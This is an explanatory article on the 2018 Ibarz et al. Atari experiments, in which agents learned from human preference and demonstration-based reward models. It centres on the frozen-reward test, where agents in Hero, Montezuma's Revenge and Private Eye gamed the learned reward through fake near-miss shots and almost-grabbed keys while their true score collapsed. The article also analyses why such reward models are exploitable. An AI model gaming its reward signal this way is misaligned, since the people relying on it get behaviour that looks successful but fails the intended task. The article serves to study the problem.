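# How Atari agents exploited frozen learned reward models (Ibarz et al., 2018)

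## What was the 2018 system, and how did it learn a reward?

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) describes how six researchers at two AI laboratories, DeepMind and OpenAI, trained software agents to play nine Atari video games without seeing the score. The agents got their reward from a neural network that had learned to tell good play from bad using human demonstrations and human judgments of short video clips. As a check, the researchers also froze finished reward networks and trained new agents against them. In three games, those agents collected more and more reward while their play got worse.

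### Why learn a reward at all

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An agent (the program that acts) observes its environment, picks an action, receives a number as its reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that gets +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it turns the heater on and off at random, but after enough tries it settles on heating when the room is cold.

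More precisely, the agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The Atari agents used $\gamma = 0.99$, so a reward 100 steps away counted for a little over a third of an immediate one.

The reward function is the rule that assigns these numbers, and somebody has to write it. For a thermostat, that takes one line. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the harder example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The rule would have to work from the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation of it will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. Judging how well a robot does these tasks is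 much easier than writing a rule for them. In the same project, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgments, which took less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, and it produced a less elegant flip.

The method uses people's feedback on behaviour to train a second neural network, the reward model, to predict reward, and then trains the agent on those predictions. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, describe this as separating what to achieve from how to achieve it. Most real tasks have no score, but Atari games do, which makes them convenient for testing the method. Researchers can hide the score from the agent and use it afterwards to check whether the agent learned to play the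 game or something else.

### What the 2018 paper added

Borja Ibarz, Jan Leike, Tobias Pohlen and Shane Legg of DeepMind wrote the 2018 paper with Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei of OpenAI. Leike, Legg and Amodei had also worked on the 2017 paper, and the new system reused most of the earlier system's design.

Learning from clip comparisons alone had two weaknesses. An agent that starts by acting at random sees very little of a difficult game, so its clips look alike and a person can teach it little by comparing them. Comparisons also convey only a few hundred bits of information per hour. Ibarz and colleagues tried to fix both problems by adding demonstrations, which are recordings of a skilled person playing.

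Six of their nine games came from the earlier work: Beamrider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q\*bert and Seaquest. They added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because these need a lot of exploration before the agent scores any points. These are also the three games in which the frozen reward models failed. They covered the on-screen score with a black box so that neither network could read it. They also withheld the signals for losing a life and for the end of a game, which would have given the agent extra information about the task.

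### The training loop

The agent learned with DQfD, an algorithm that Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*. DQfD trains a network to estimate how much future reward each possible action will bring. The network first trains only on demonstrations, with an extra loss term that pushes its estimate for the demonstrator's action above those for the alternatives. The agent then plays the game itself and keeps learning from a mix of its own experience and the demonstrations, which stay in its memory permanently.

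The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. An expert game tester plays the game. The recordings were the ones Hester and colleagues had used, three to nine episodes per game.
2. The agent trains on the recordings until it roughly imitates them.
3. The imitating agent plays, and the system cuts random pairs of clips out of its play. Each clip lasts 25 agent steps, about 1.7 seconds.
4. An annotator compares the two clips in each pair and marks one as better, or both as equally good. If the annotator cannot compare them, the system throws the pair away. The first batch has 500 of these preference labels.
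5. The reward model trains on the labels.
6. The agent goes through the demonstrations a second time, because parts of DQfD need a reward for every step and the reward model can now supply one.
7. The agent plays 100,000 steps, learning to maximise the predicted reward. The system picks new clips from that play, the annotator labels them, and the reward model trains again on the whole collection of labels. This step then repeats, 500 times in all.

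Early in some runs, the system also paired each clip from the imitating agent with a random clip from the demonstrations and automatically labelled the demonstration as better. This added 1,000 labels without taking any human time.

The reward model was a small convolutional network, a standard type for images. It took four consecutive greyscale frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and output one number, the predicted reward. The input did not include which button the agent had pressed, and adding that information did not help when it was tried.

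Training ran for 500 iterations of 100,000 steps each, or 50 million steps in total. The full schedule used 6,800 labels, with an initial 500 followed by 6,300 more at a falling rate. The rate had dropped to half its starting value after 5 million steps and to a tenth after 45 million. Other runs used a half, a quarter or a sixth as many labels. At the paper's estimate of 750 labels an hour, the full schedule would take about nine hours of judging. The labelled clips covered at most 340,000 agent steps, less than 1% of the total.

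### From labels to a number

A label only ranks two clips, while the agent needs a reward at every step. The bridge between them is a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. Write $\hat r(o)$ for the predicted reward on an observation $o$, and add it up over each clip:

$$R_1 = \sum_{o \in \text{clip 1}} \hat r(o), \qquad R_2 = \sum_{o \in \text{clip 2}} \hat r(o)$$

The probability that the annotator prefers clip 1 is then taken to be

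$$\hat P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

If the predicted rewards sum to 1 on the first clip and 0 on the second, the probability that the first is preferred is $e/(e+1)$, or about 0.73. Sums of 11 and 10 would give the same probability, since only the difference matters. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

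Annotators sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better, so the system assumes that 10% of answers are coin flips and replaces $\hat P$ with $0.9\hat P + 0.05$. In the example, 0.73 becomes 0.71. The adjusted probability never exceeds 0.95, which limits the effect of a wrong answer on an easy pair.

Training means adjusting the network so that its probabilities match the labels. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss, summed over all labelled pairs:

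$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left[\, \mu_1 \log \hat P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \log \hat P(2 \succ 1) \,\right]$$

Here $(\mu_1, \mu_2)$ is (1, 0) if the annotator chose clip 1, (0, 1) for clip 2, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. In the worked case, with the allowance for errors, the pair adds 0.35 to the loss if the annotator preferred clip 1 and 1.23 if the annotator preferred clip 2. If the annotator preferred clip 2, training would lower the predicted reward on frames like those in clip 1 and raise it on frames like those in clip 2. A tie would move the two clips' total predicted rewards closer together.

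Comparisons depend only on differences between rewards, so they cannot fix the reward's zero point. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every reward does not change the likelihood of the data. Ibarz and colleagues treated the scale as arbitrary too. Every 100,000 steps, they normalized the reward model's output to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. They found the value 0.05 by trial, since deep reinforcement learning is sensitive to the size of its rewards.

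Ibarz et al. had only a few thousand pairs to train on, so they worried about overfitting, where a network memorises its examples and does badly on new ones. They held back over a third of the labels as a test set and tightened the constraints on the network whenever its test error rose too far above its training error. They also added random noise to the images.

Lambert describes the Bradley-Terry reward model as still the most common kind used to train language models. There it is trained on comparisons of two written answers to a prompt instead of two clips.

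### Who did the judging

In most runs, the clips were labelled not by a person but by a synthetic oracle, a program that looked up the true score each clip earned and preferred the higher-scoring one. The oracle was fast and free, which made it practical to run each setup three times and vary the number of labels. It also made the results easier to interpret, because with a human annotator, predicted reward and true score can diverge just because the person wanted something other than points. The oracle's preferences followed the score alone in Pong, but in every other game they also included a penalty when a game ended, to make up for the missing end-of-game signal.

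Human contractors did the labelling in a smaller set of runs, with either the full schedule or half of it. They had no background in reinforcement learning and, as in 2017, were told to judge only what they could see in the clips. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) shows the screen from the earlier project, with two clips side by side and buttons for left, right, tie and "can't tell".

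The oracle labelled new clips right after each iteration, while the contractors' labels came in about every six hours, or roughly every 12 iterations. The agent could therefore play more than a million steps between batches of human labels.

### How well it worked

The paper's main comparison was with pure imitation, where an agent copies the demonstrations and never gets any reward. The abstract reports that the new method beat imitation in 7 of the 9 games, though the results section names only Private Eye as an exception. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play, and in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye the agent made no progress without them.

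The table gives average scores for the game tester, for agents trained on the learned reward with the full schedule and the automatic labels, and for DQfD agents trained on the true score.

| Game | Game tester | Learned reward | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
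| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Ibarz and colleagues claimed superhuman play in Pong and Enduro, meaning that the agent scored better than their one human tester, who on average lost at Pong. The agent's average score in Breakout was also above the tester's, but they did not count that game, where scores varied a lot from run to run. In most of the other games the agent was far behind the tester, and in seven of the nine games it did worse than an agent that could see the score. Still, this was a good result for 2018, given that the agent learned from feedback on under 1% of its play.

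Human labels worked about as well as the oracle's in most games. They worked better in Beamrider and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

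## What happened when new agents were trained against frozen reward models?

An agent trained on a learned reward can get a low true score because the reward model is wrong or because the agent failed to maximise it. To examine the reward models more closely, Ibarz and colleagues took them from successful runs, stopped training them, and used them to train new agents.

### How the test worked

For each game, the researchers took the best run that used the full schedule of 6,800 labels, froze its reward model, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. After 50 million steps, they compared the new agent's true score with the scores from normal training, where the reward model had kept learning from online feedback.

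Ibarz et al. expected the finished reward model to make the task easier for a new agent. The original agent started with a model trained on a few hundred labels, and that model changed 500 times during the agent's training. The new agent had the final version from its first step.

Normal training also holds the reward model fixed, but only for 100,000 steps at a time. The frozen test made that period 500 times as long. It also removed a way of correcting rewards for past play. DQfD, the algorithm that trains the agent, stores up to a million steps of the agent's past play and keeps learning from them. Each time it reuses a step, it computes the reward from the current reward model instead of using a stored value. In normal training, an update to the reward model therefore changes the reward for old play as well as new. With a frozen model, a step that got too much reward at first continues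 to get too much whenever it is reused.

### Results in the nine games

The frozen model was not significantly better than online training in any game. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it was much worse.

For comparison, agents with online feedback averaged about 35,000 points in Hero, 3,000 in Montezuma's Revenge and 52,000 in Private Eye. The paper by Ibarz and colleagues plots the scores of the frozen runs but gives no numbers for them. A reviewer asked whether the true score at the end of the learning curves was still acceptable. The published text says only that it was much worse than with online training and that it "plummets".

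Those learning curves cover the three games where training went wrong. Each plot shows one agent's average true score and average predicted reward per episode over the course of training. The predicted reward rises while the true score falls. Only the directions of the two curves are comparable, because the reward model's scale is arbitrary.

The agents trained against frozen reward models got steadily better at collecting predicted reward, while their true scores fell from a level they had already reached. People sometimes summarise this result as a lack of progress, but that describes the runs without demonstrations in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. When an agent makes no progress, its predicted reward usually stays flat and somebody will notice. In these three games the predicted reward rose, so anyone watching the training run would have needed the true score to see the problem.

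The six other games were Beamrider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q\*bert and Seaquest. The paper discusses them only as part of its general finding that freezing the reward model brought no significant improvement. Some of these games are stronger evidence than others that a frozen model can be safe. In Pong and Enduro, the online agents played well, so scores had plenty of room to fall, and the paper reports no collapse. In Seaquest, the online agent never learned to bring its submarine up for air, and its score was too low to fall much further. Breakout scores varied so much between runs that even a fairly large difference would have been hard to detect.

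The comparison also suggested to Ibarz and colleagues that training the agent and the reward model together is "not intrinsically problematic". If a changing reward made learning harder, a finished and stable one should have helped, and it didn't. This reasoning is plausible but not conclusive. Freezing the model could have helped by making the reward stable and hurt by leaving its errors uncorrected, and in some games the two effects might have roughly cancelled out.

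### What the agents did instead

The researchers published videos of the three agents. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, included them in *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of systems that satisfy the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The list quotes the video captions, which briefly describe each exploit.

In Hero, the player earns points by shooting spiders with a laser. The reward model rewarded shots that seem about to hit a spider but "barely miss it". Jan Leike, one of the paper's authors, explained the trick in the Future of Life Institute interview *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019). The agent stands very close to the spider and starts to shoot, then turns around so the shot goes the other way. The predicted reward rises as if a hit were coming, but the spider survives,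 so the agent can repeat the trick over and over, and does.

A little arithmetic shows why an agent would prefer this to killing spiders. Suppose that an apparent hit is worth one unit of predicted reward, whether or not the spider dies. Suppose also that a fake shot takes 10 steps to repeat, while an agent that kills the spider needs 100 steps to reach the next one. These numbers are made up, but the discount factor of 0.99 is the one the agents used. The two strategies are then worth

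$$\text{faking: } \frac{1}{1-0.99^{10}} \approx 10.5, \qquad \text{killing: } \frac{1}{1-0.99^{100}} \approx 1.6$$

Faking a hit is worth more than six times as much as killing the spider. An agent that maximises predicted reward would have a reason to avoid the kill even if the reward model gave a miss only the same reward as a hit, because a miss leaves the target in place to shoot at again. The agent's true score would then suffer.

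Montezuma's Revenge is a platform game in which the player collects keys to open doors. According to the caption, the reward model gave reward too early, for an action that seemed to lead to grabbing the key but didn't. In Private Eye, where the player is a detective, it rewarded actions that seemed to lead to capturing a suspect but didn't. The captions for these two games don't mention repetition, but the same incentive to repeat the action probably applied, because an agent can keep earning reward for almost grabbing a key until it grabs it.

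All three exploits involve the moments just before a scoring event. The agents played much as a good player would but left out the final step that earns points. Ibarz and colleagues connect the exploits to imprecise timing in the learned reward.

Other agents have cheated at Montezuma's Revenge in ways that raised the true score. *Specification Gaming Examples* lists one that used an emulator flaw to make a key reappear and another that used a bug to stay in the treasure room and collect unlimited points. The agent in the frozen test exploited the learned reward rather than the game, and it earned no game points.

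Leike and colleagues reprint one of the learning curves as their example of reward gaming, where the reward function mistakenly gives high reward to undesired behaviour. They distinguish this from reward tampering, where an agent interferes with the process that computes the reward, for instance by changing the code. The Atari test involved no tampering, since the frozen networks worked as trained and the agents only pressed buttons in the game.

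Strange behaviour that earns a high reward can be a good strategy. Leike and colleagues give the example of move 37 by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. No human would have played it, and it helped win the game. Someone who saw only that the predicted reward was rising and that the agent approached spiders oddly could not be sure whether it had found a loophole or a better strategy, but in Atari the true score shows which it was.

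### Limits of the comparison

The learning curves show one run per game, each with a different random starting point (a "seed"). The caption, "only one seed shown per game", suggests that there were others, but the paper doesn't report how many or whether they all collapsed in the same way. It also uses the word "significantly" without naming a statistical test. Three online runs per game are enough to make a large collapse convincing, but too few to tell a small loss from no loss, as the other six games would require.

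The researchers took the frozen reward model from the best run and compared the new agent with the average of all the online runs. This should have favoured the new agent, which makes the three failures more striking. But the best run may not have had the best reward model. Its agent may have been lucky in what it found while exploring, which wouldn't help a new agent.

Neither the text nor the caption specifies whether the labels used to train the frozen reward models came from the synthetic oracle or from people. If they came from people, part of the gap between predicted reward and true score could arise because the labellers judged play by a different goal than the game score. Two details suggest that the labels came from the oracle. "Best seed" implies a choice between several runs, but the researchers had only one human-labelled run per game for a related analysis of the reward models.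 The appendix also discusses the exploits in a list of observations about models trained on synthetic labels. If the labels were synthetic, a difference in goals explains little of the gap.

It is also unclear whether the comparison used the automatic labels that rank demonstrations above the first clips of the agent's play. These labels improved results only in the three games where training against a frozen reward model later failed. In Private Eye, preference feedback without the labels made the agent worse than plain imitation. The online averages for the three games come from runs that used the labels, so those averages may not be the exact baseline for the frozen test.

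"From scratch" is also left undefined. The new agents may have started with random behaviour or first trained on the demonstrations, as the original agent did. The second seems more likely, since agents without demonstrations would have had no score to lose in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. If the new agents did train on the demonstrations, the exploits were stronger than they look, because the predicted reward from near misses had to overcome DQfD's constant pull towards the demonstrator's play.

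The largest weakness is that the test changed two things at once. The reward model stopped learning, and the agent was new. The paper reports only two of the four possible combinations:

| | Reward model keeps learning | Reward model frozen |
|---|---|---|
| **Original agent** | Normal training | Not reported |
| **New agent** | Not reported | The frozen test |

If the researchers had frozen the reward model and kept training the original agent, a similar collapse in its score would have shown that the lack of updates was enough to cause the failure. Continued good play would have suggested that the switch to a new agent mattered more. All 6,800 labels in the full schedule came from the first run, so the reward model had learned to judge the kinds of play the original agent produced as it improved. A second agent starts with different random choices and can reach situations that the annotator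 never saw in the first run.

The experiments did not include a run with a new agent and continued labelling, which would have tested whether fresh labels could repair a finished model. About 1,800 of the 6,300 labels collected during the main training loop fell within the first 5 million steps, a tenth of the run. The original agent therefore got the most correction while its behaviour was changing fastest, whereas the new agent got none during the same early period.

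Ibarz and colleagues emphasize the lack of updates to the reward model, arguing that an annotator could have penalized the exploits once they became common in the agent's play. Their comparison is consistent with this explanation, but it can't separate the effect of stopping the labels from that of starting again with a new agent.

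## Why could reward models that fit their data be exploited?

The agents needed a reward at every step, but the annotator judged only clips of 25 steps. Ibarz and colleagues trace the exploits to this mismatch. They found that predicted reward matched the true score less closely over short stretches of play than over long ones. They argue that this made the reward models exploitable in games where an agent can benefit from badly timed reward.

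### Labels for clips, rewards for steps

The reward model learns from the total predicted reward of each clip, so moving reward from one step to another within a clip doesn't change the training loss on that clip. Suppose a player grabs a key and the reward model gives the reward five steps too early, during the approach. There are 30 possible positions for a 25-step clip that includes the early reward, the grab, or both. In 20 of them the clip includes both, so its total is correct. The total is wrong only in the other ten, where the clip ends before the grab or starts after the early reward.

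Enough labeled clips like these would correct the timing, but they are rare when the agent seldom scores. If an agent grabbed a key once every 1,000 steps, about 340 of the 13,600 clips in the full schedule would show the grab, and about 70 would stop in the five steps before it. In about 95% of the pairs, neither clip would show a grab, so the oracle would normally call them equal. Ibarz and colleagues say preference learning is harder in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye partly because few labels are informative.

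Labels also convey little about the size of a reward. The label is the same whether a 10-point clip is compared with an 11-point clip or a 100-point clip. To learn the difference, the reward model needs other comparisons that link the 11-point and 100-point clips through intermediate scores. In Seaquest, the labels didn't show how much more the player earns by surfacing with a full load of divers than by shooting enemies.

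*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes a trade-off in clip length. Shorter clips make it easier to work out which step earned the reward, but longer clips let each comparison cover a richer combination of events.

A timing error in a reward model can matter a lot. Suppose the model gives 1 unit of reward for approaching a key and nothing for taking it.

| Behaviour over 1,000 steps | Predicted reward | Keys taken |
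|---|---|---|
| Wanders around elsewhere | 0 | 0 |
| Walks up to the key, takes it and moves on | 1 | 1 |
| Repeats a 20-step loop beside the key | 50 | 0 |

In the first two rows, predicted reward equals the number of keys taken, so the reward model looks perfect when judged only on play like that. The loop scores no points but earns 50 times as much predicted reward as taking the key.

The damage from such an error depends on the game. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, identify two conditions that make it severe: the agent cannot return often to the state that earns the true reward, but it can easily stay in or return to a state that leads there. In their example, an agent has to wait before it can reach a stepping stone, where it loses 1 point, and then a goal. Suppose the wait averages 100 steps and the goal is worth 20 points. If a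 faulty reward function gives +1 for the stepping stone instead of −1, the agent earns 1 point per step by staying there, but only about 0.2 per step by going on to the goal and starting again. An agent that maximises the faulty reward therefore stays on the stepping stone and loses 1 point of true reward at every step.

Marklund and colleagues cite the Atari agents as a real case. They report that the agent in Montezuma's Revenge stayed at the top of a ladder indefinitely, and that the one in Private Eye kept moving left and right below a suspect's window. They attribute the misplaced reward to people preferring clips that look promising, even when nothing has happened yet. This explanation would not apply if the frozen models were trained with the synthetic oracle, as seems likely, because the oracle did not reward promising positions. But an agent can exploit early reward under the same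 two conditions, whatever caused the error.

### Good fit did not mean safety

Ibarz and colleagues checked how well each reward model fitted its labels by comparing its training loss with the lowest loss possible. On a clear preference, the loss can in principle approach zero. On a tie, the best prediction is even odds, which still costs $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. The average loss per label therefore has a lower bound:

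$$\text{lower bound} = 0.693 \times \text{share of ties}$$

A loss close to this bound means that the reward model explains nearly everything in its labels that it could explain. The results do not line up with the outcome of the frozen test:

| Game | Training loss | Agent trained on the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| Beamrider, Breakout | Close to the bound | No collapse reported |
| Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye | Close to the bound | Exploited it |
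| Hero | 50% to 100% above | Exploited it |
| Q\*bert, Seaquest | 50% to 100% above | No collapse reported |
| Enduro | More than four times the bound | No collapse reported |

Part of the reason is that, in a game with few points, a reward model can have a loss close to the lower bound and still have learned almost nothing about what earns them. When 95% of pairs are ties, as in the key example, the bound is 0.658. A network that predicted even odds for every pair would have a loss of 0.693, only 5% higher.

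In Enduro, a racing game, the player continuously earns points according to speed. Two nearly identical clips can differ by one point, so the oracle rarely calls a tie and the bound is low. If 5% of the pairs were ties, even a perfect model would have a loss of about 0.083, more than double the bound of 0.035, because the system's allowance for labelling errors keeps the loss on a clear preference above 0.051. The Enduro model missed many small differences, but it learned to recognise important events such as crashes, and its predicted reward was highly correlated with the score. The game also has no obvious equivalent of almost grabbing a key, since a fast car is already earning points.

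The researchers also plotted predicted reward against true score. They took the agent and reward model from a successful run, stopped training both, and added up each quantity over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. With a perfect reward model, all the points would lie on a straight line. Its slope and height don't matter, because the scale and zero point of the predicted reward are arbitrary. With synthetic labels, the points for most games came reasonably close to a line, especially over 1,000 steps, and Ibarz and colleagues count Montezuma's Revenge as a success.

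But longer stretches hide errors in timing. A reward predicted five steps early changes a stretch's total only if the stretch starts or ends between the prediction and the real event. Among stretches that include at least one of the two, this happens in a third of those 25 steps long but only 1% of those 1,000 steps long. The plots also show only the play of the agent that trained alongside the reward model. In the key example, the looping agent's play would give a point far from the line, at 50 units of predicted reward and no keys, but the point would appear in the plot only if the original agent also played that way.

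Accuracy on labelled comparisons is a poor guide to how useful a reward model will be. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. It compared each reward model's accuracy with how much the language model improved, using a separate reward model to stand in for the true reward. The correlation was below 0.4 and sometimes negative, even with versions of the accuracy measure designed to exclude harmless errors.

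### Play without labels

Both checks measure a reward model on play from the run that produced its labels. Even the labels that Ibarz and colleagues held back for testing came from that run. When a new agent moves into states without labels, the situations differ from those in the reward model's training data, which is called distribution shift. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse, because the agent moves towards whatever earns a high predicted reward, even where the prediction is too high.

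These states can look ordinary. A few frames of an agent about to shoot a spider probably look much the same whether the shot will hit or miss. In the original run, such moments would often have led to points. The new agent repeatedly produced them without scoring, and the labels may have included few examples of this pattern.

*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) gives a simple example of a reward model that matched its training data for the wrong reason. The researchers trained a network on the true reward in a small grid, where an agent earns 1 point for reaching and covering a goal block. The network's output was close to the true reward on this data, but it had learned to output 1 whenever no goal block was visible. When the researchers deleted the block from the image, the output was still close to 1.

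In a second grid with two goal blocks, the network's outputs were badly wrong, yet agents trained on them scored almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. Michaud and colleagues point out that the mistake would matter if the grid contained an object that removed the goal blocks, since the agent would then have a reason to go to that object instead.

A reward model's error on a few answers can come to affect most of them once training favours it. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a language model that rarely gives bad answers and an automated judge that overrates them. Suppose that 1% of the answers are bad, with a true reward of −1, but the judge gives them +1. All other answers have a true reward of 0, which the judge scores correctly. On a random sample, the judge is correct 99% of the time. In the paper's model, training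 multiplies the odds of a bad answer by $e^{\beta}$, where $\beta$ measures how strongly training favours high reward. With $\beta = 10$, the share of bad answers rises from 1% to 99.6%.

### The direct follow-up

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied the frozen test itself, which they called relearning. Their main environment was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated robot earns reward for running forward and loses some for using its motors. They trained every reward model on 2,000 synthetic comparisons but varied how long the first agent trained between batches of labels, for a total of 1 million to 8 million steps. For each setting, they trained ten reward models and five new agents on each, for 50 relearning runs.

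The longer the first agent trained, the better it ran and the worse the new agents did. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the mix of labelled clips explains this. In the 8-million-step runs, most of the clips showed good running, while those from the 1-million-step runs covered bad, middling and good behaviour more evenly. A new agent starts by moving randomly, and a reward model trained mostly on good running may guide it poorly. The Atari runs had about 7,400 training steps per label, compared with 4,000 in the longest HalfCheetah runs, so the same problem could have occurred there.

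A second experiment used a 20-by-20 grid divided into two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in one of them. The first agents rarely left that room, so the reward models had few labels from the other one and sometimes wrongly gave its cells high rewards. With a single reward network, some new agents did much better than the first agents, but almost as many did much worse, with scores close to zero. The researchers then used an ensemble, which averaged five networks trained on different random samples of the labels. All the new agents then did at least as well as the first ones, because averaging reduced the mistaken high rewards.

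Ibarz and colleagues used a single reward network. The 2017 system used an ensemble to choose clips for labelling, but they dropped it because it slowed training and worked no better than choosing clips at random. An ensemble might have removed some errors in unfamiliar states. It would probably have done less to correct badly timed rewards, since all five networks would learn from the same kind of clip totals and could make the same mistake.

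McKinney and colleagues, who used simple environments, doubt that their results explain the Atari failures and write that it is unclear whether "precisely the same phenomenon" is at work. In a different small grid, training the first agent for longer did not hurt relearning. If poor guidance at the start were the whole problem, the new Atari agents should have struggled from the beginning, but their learning curves show that their true score reached a reasonable level and then fell.

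### What low error can guarantee

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, ask when a low error on the training data guarantees a good agent. Let $r$ be the true reward, $\hat r$ the predicted reward, and $D$ the distribution of states and actions in the training data. The error is the average gap between the two rewards, as a fraction of the range of the true reward:

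$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\frac{|\hat r - r|}{\text{range}(r)}\right] \le \epsilon$$

They measure the resulting agent by its regret. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected true return of a policy $\pi$, then

$$\text{regret}(\pi) = \frac{J_{\max} - J(\pi)}{J_{\max} - J_{\min}}$$

which is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst.

The first result is reassuring. If the training data gives every combination of state and action some probability, then for any acceptable regret $L$ there is an error $\epsilon$ small enough to keep the regret below $L$. Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper gives a sufficient condition:

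$$\epsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{\text{range}(J)}{\text{range}(r)} \cdot \min D \cdot L$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\min D$ is the probability of the rarest combination. If that probability is one in a million and the acceptable regret is 0.1, the error must be below about 0.00000007, even in the most favourable case. Atari games have far more than a million possible screens, so no realistic amount of labelling would meet this condition.

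The second result holds the allowed error fixed and describes training data that would still allow a bad outcome. Suppose some policy has regret of at least $L$, and everything it does makes up less than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training data. Then a reward model can give the highest possible reward to all of that behaviour, be exactly right everywhere else, and still have an average error below $\epsilon$. An agent that maximises this predicted reward can follow the bad policy. With an allowed error of 1%, a loop beside a key could be such a policy if its states and actions made up less than 1% of the labelled play.

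In games with many separate ways to play badly, no choice of training data avoids the problem. For an error of $\epsilon$, the data cannot cover all the bad policies well enough if there are at least $1/\epsilon$ that never visit the same states and actions. If the error is 1%, 100 such policies are enough. Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems remain when training penalises an agent for moving away from a reference policy.

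Fluri stresses that this is a worst-case analysis. It shows that a harmful reward model with low error exists, but doesn't estimate how likely training is to produce one. Deep learning often does better than the worst case, and Fluri leaves open how many of the failures seen in practice the theory explains.

Even if a reward model has such an error, an agent may not find it. Shang and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of the training used on language models, that errors on outputs very unlikely at the start have little effect over a limited period of training. The Atari agents used a different algorithm, and their exploits were close to good play. An agent that has learned to approach a spider and shoot will sometimes miss by accident, and if the reward model rewards the miss, training encourages the agent to miss again.

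## Does feedback during training prevent the exploitation?

Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the feedback had stopped. They concluded that a human can effectively prevent reward hacking in Atari games by continuing to give feedback, which lets them mark down exploits as they appear. In later experiments, though, fresh feedback usually reduced exploitation but didn't always stop it, and some agents did well on a frozen reward.

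### How new labels can correct an exploit

Christiano and colleagues had already tested training without online feedback in 2017. They collected all the labels at the start of training, so the reward model learned only from early play. The Atari version used 5,500 synthetic labels and three runs per game. The agents did poorly, and some behaved strangely. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

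Their explanation is that an agent's play changes as it learns, so labels on early play capture only part of the true reward. A beginner at Pong loses most points, so its clips probably contain many examples of losing and few of winning. An agent that never misses the ball could then get nearly all the reward available from a model trained on those clips.

Unlike the frozen test, the 2017 test kept the same agent throughout, so it shows that a lack of later labels can be enough to cause bad behaviour. This result may not apply to the frozen reward models of 2018, because they had labels from a complete run, while the 2017 models had labels only on early play.

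The number of new labels limits how fast online feedback can correct an exploit. Under the full schedule, the annotator labelled about 50 pairs per iteration at the start of training and about 5 at the end. Suppose that, late in training, a tenth of the agent's clips show a fake shot like those in Hero. Five pairs contain ten clips, so the chance that at least one clip shows the exploit is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

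If one clip in a pair shows a fake shot and the other shows a real kill, the oracle prefers the real kill. If nothing happens in the other clip, the oracle calls a tie, which also helps. Suppose the reward model predicts a total of 5 for the fake shot and 0 for the uneventful clip. The tie then adds 1.47 to the loss, more than the minimum of 0.69 for a tie, so training moves the two totals closer together.

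The correction can still take a while, because late in a run five new labels have to compete with more than 6,000 old ones.

### What online feedback did not fix

In some online runs, the true score fell for a time while the predicted reward rose, as in the frozen runs. Ibarz and colleagues saw this especially when the labels contained mistakes. Their human annotators mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs. Simulated errors at that rate had little effect in most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge.

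Other problems came from labels that the annotators gave deliberately. They preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. This created what the paper calls "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour instead of encouraging exploration. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotators also marked down clips in which the player died, although dying loses no points in the game, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball to get an easy hit when play restarted.

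All of this happened with online feedback. Ibarz and colleagues describe these reward models as misaligned and don't seem to count the results as reward hacking, but an agent that drops the ball to get an easy hit is exploiting its reward much as the Hero agent did. Online feedback can correct a reward model where it differs from the annotators' preferences, but not where those preferences differ from the game's score. More labels of the same kind would not have helped, because the annotators would have gone on preferring the hits.

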